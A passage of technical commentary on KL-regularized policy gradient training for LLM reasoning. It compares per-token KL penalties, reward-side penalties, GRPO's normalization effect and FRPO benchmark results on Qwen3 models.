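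With old data, none of these versions gives the exact gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study what weights each version needs in that case. Shah and colleagues credit them with one solution, which is to multiply each token's KL estimate by its importance ratio in the loss. If gradients flow through the ratio, differentiating it adds the missing product-rule term for the divergence at each token.

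### Later tokens and GRPO's normalization

A penalty in the loss also misses something even if its gradient is exact at every token. An early token affects which later tokens the model will write, and so affects their KL terms. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that the correct on-policy weight on token t is

$$A - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_j|x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x,y_{<j})}$$

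A penalty differentiated separately at each token leaves out all the terms with j > t. Putting detached log-ratios in the reward includes them.

In GRPO, however, putting the penalty in the reward made training collapse with all three models that Yao and colleagues tested. They attribute this to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective when the rewards contain a KL term. For example, if all eight responses in a group are right, every advantage is zero without a penalty. With β = 0.001 and log-ratios that vary by about 5 between responses, the regularized rewards vary by only about 0.005, but dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the differences to about 1, so the penalty acts at full strength however small β is. Shah and colleagues probably avoided this problem because they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

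FRPO, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, normalizes the original rewards and then subtracts the detached sum of log-ratios from each token's advantage. The table gives the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, over six math benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO without KL | GRPO with KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
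| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO did far better than the ordinary KL loss with the largest model but slightly worse with the 4B model, so the theoretically correct gradient didn't always give better results.

Zhang and Ba go further and recommend keeping a per-token penalty in the loss for long reasoning. On the search tasks, their GRPO runs averaged 31.2%, compared with 10.6% for WARP, which penalizes the log-ratio of the whole response, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Noise in the whole-response log-ratio is a better argument for their position. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 3 over 1,000 tokens and 10 over 10,000. This noise would be smaller in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

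It is also possible that the divergence K3 minimizes by accident is a good one. When Zhang and Ba calculated the penalty exactly for the most likely tokens and sampled the rest, KL(π_ref‖π) scored 42.3% on the search tasks and the usual KL(π‖π_ref) scored 36.4%. Adding a term that favors less likely tokens raised the usual KL's score to 42.5%. But Yao and colleagues found that the usual direction worked better in FRPO.
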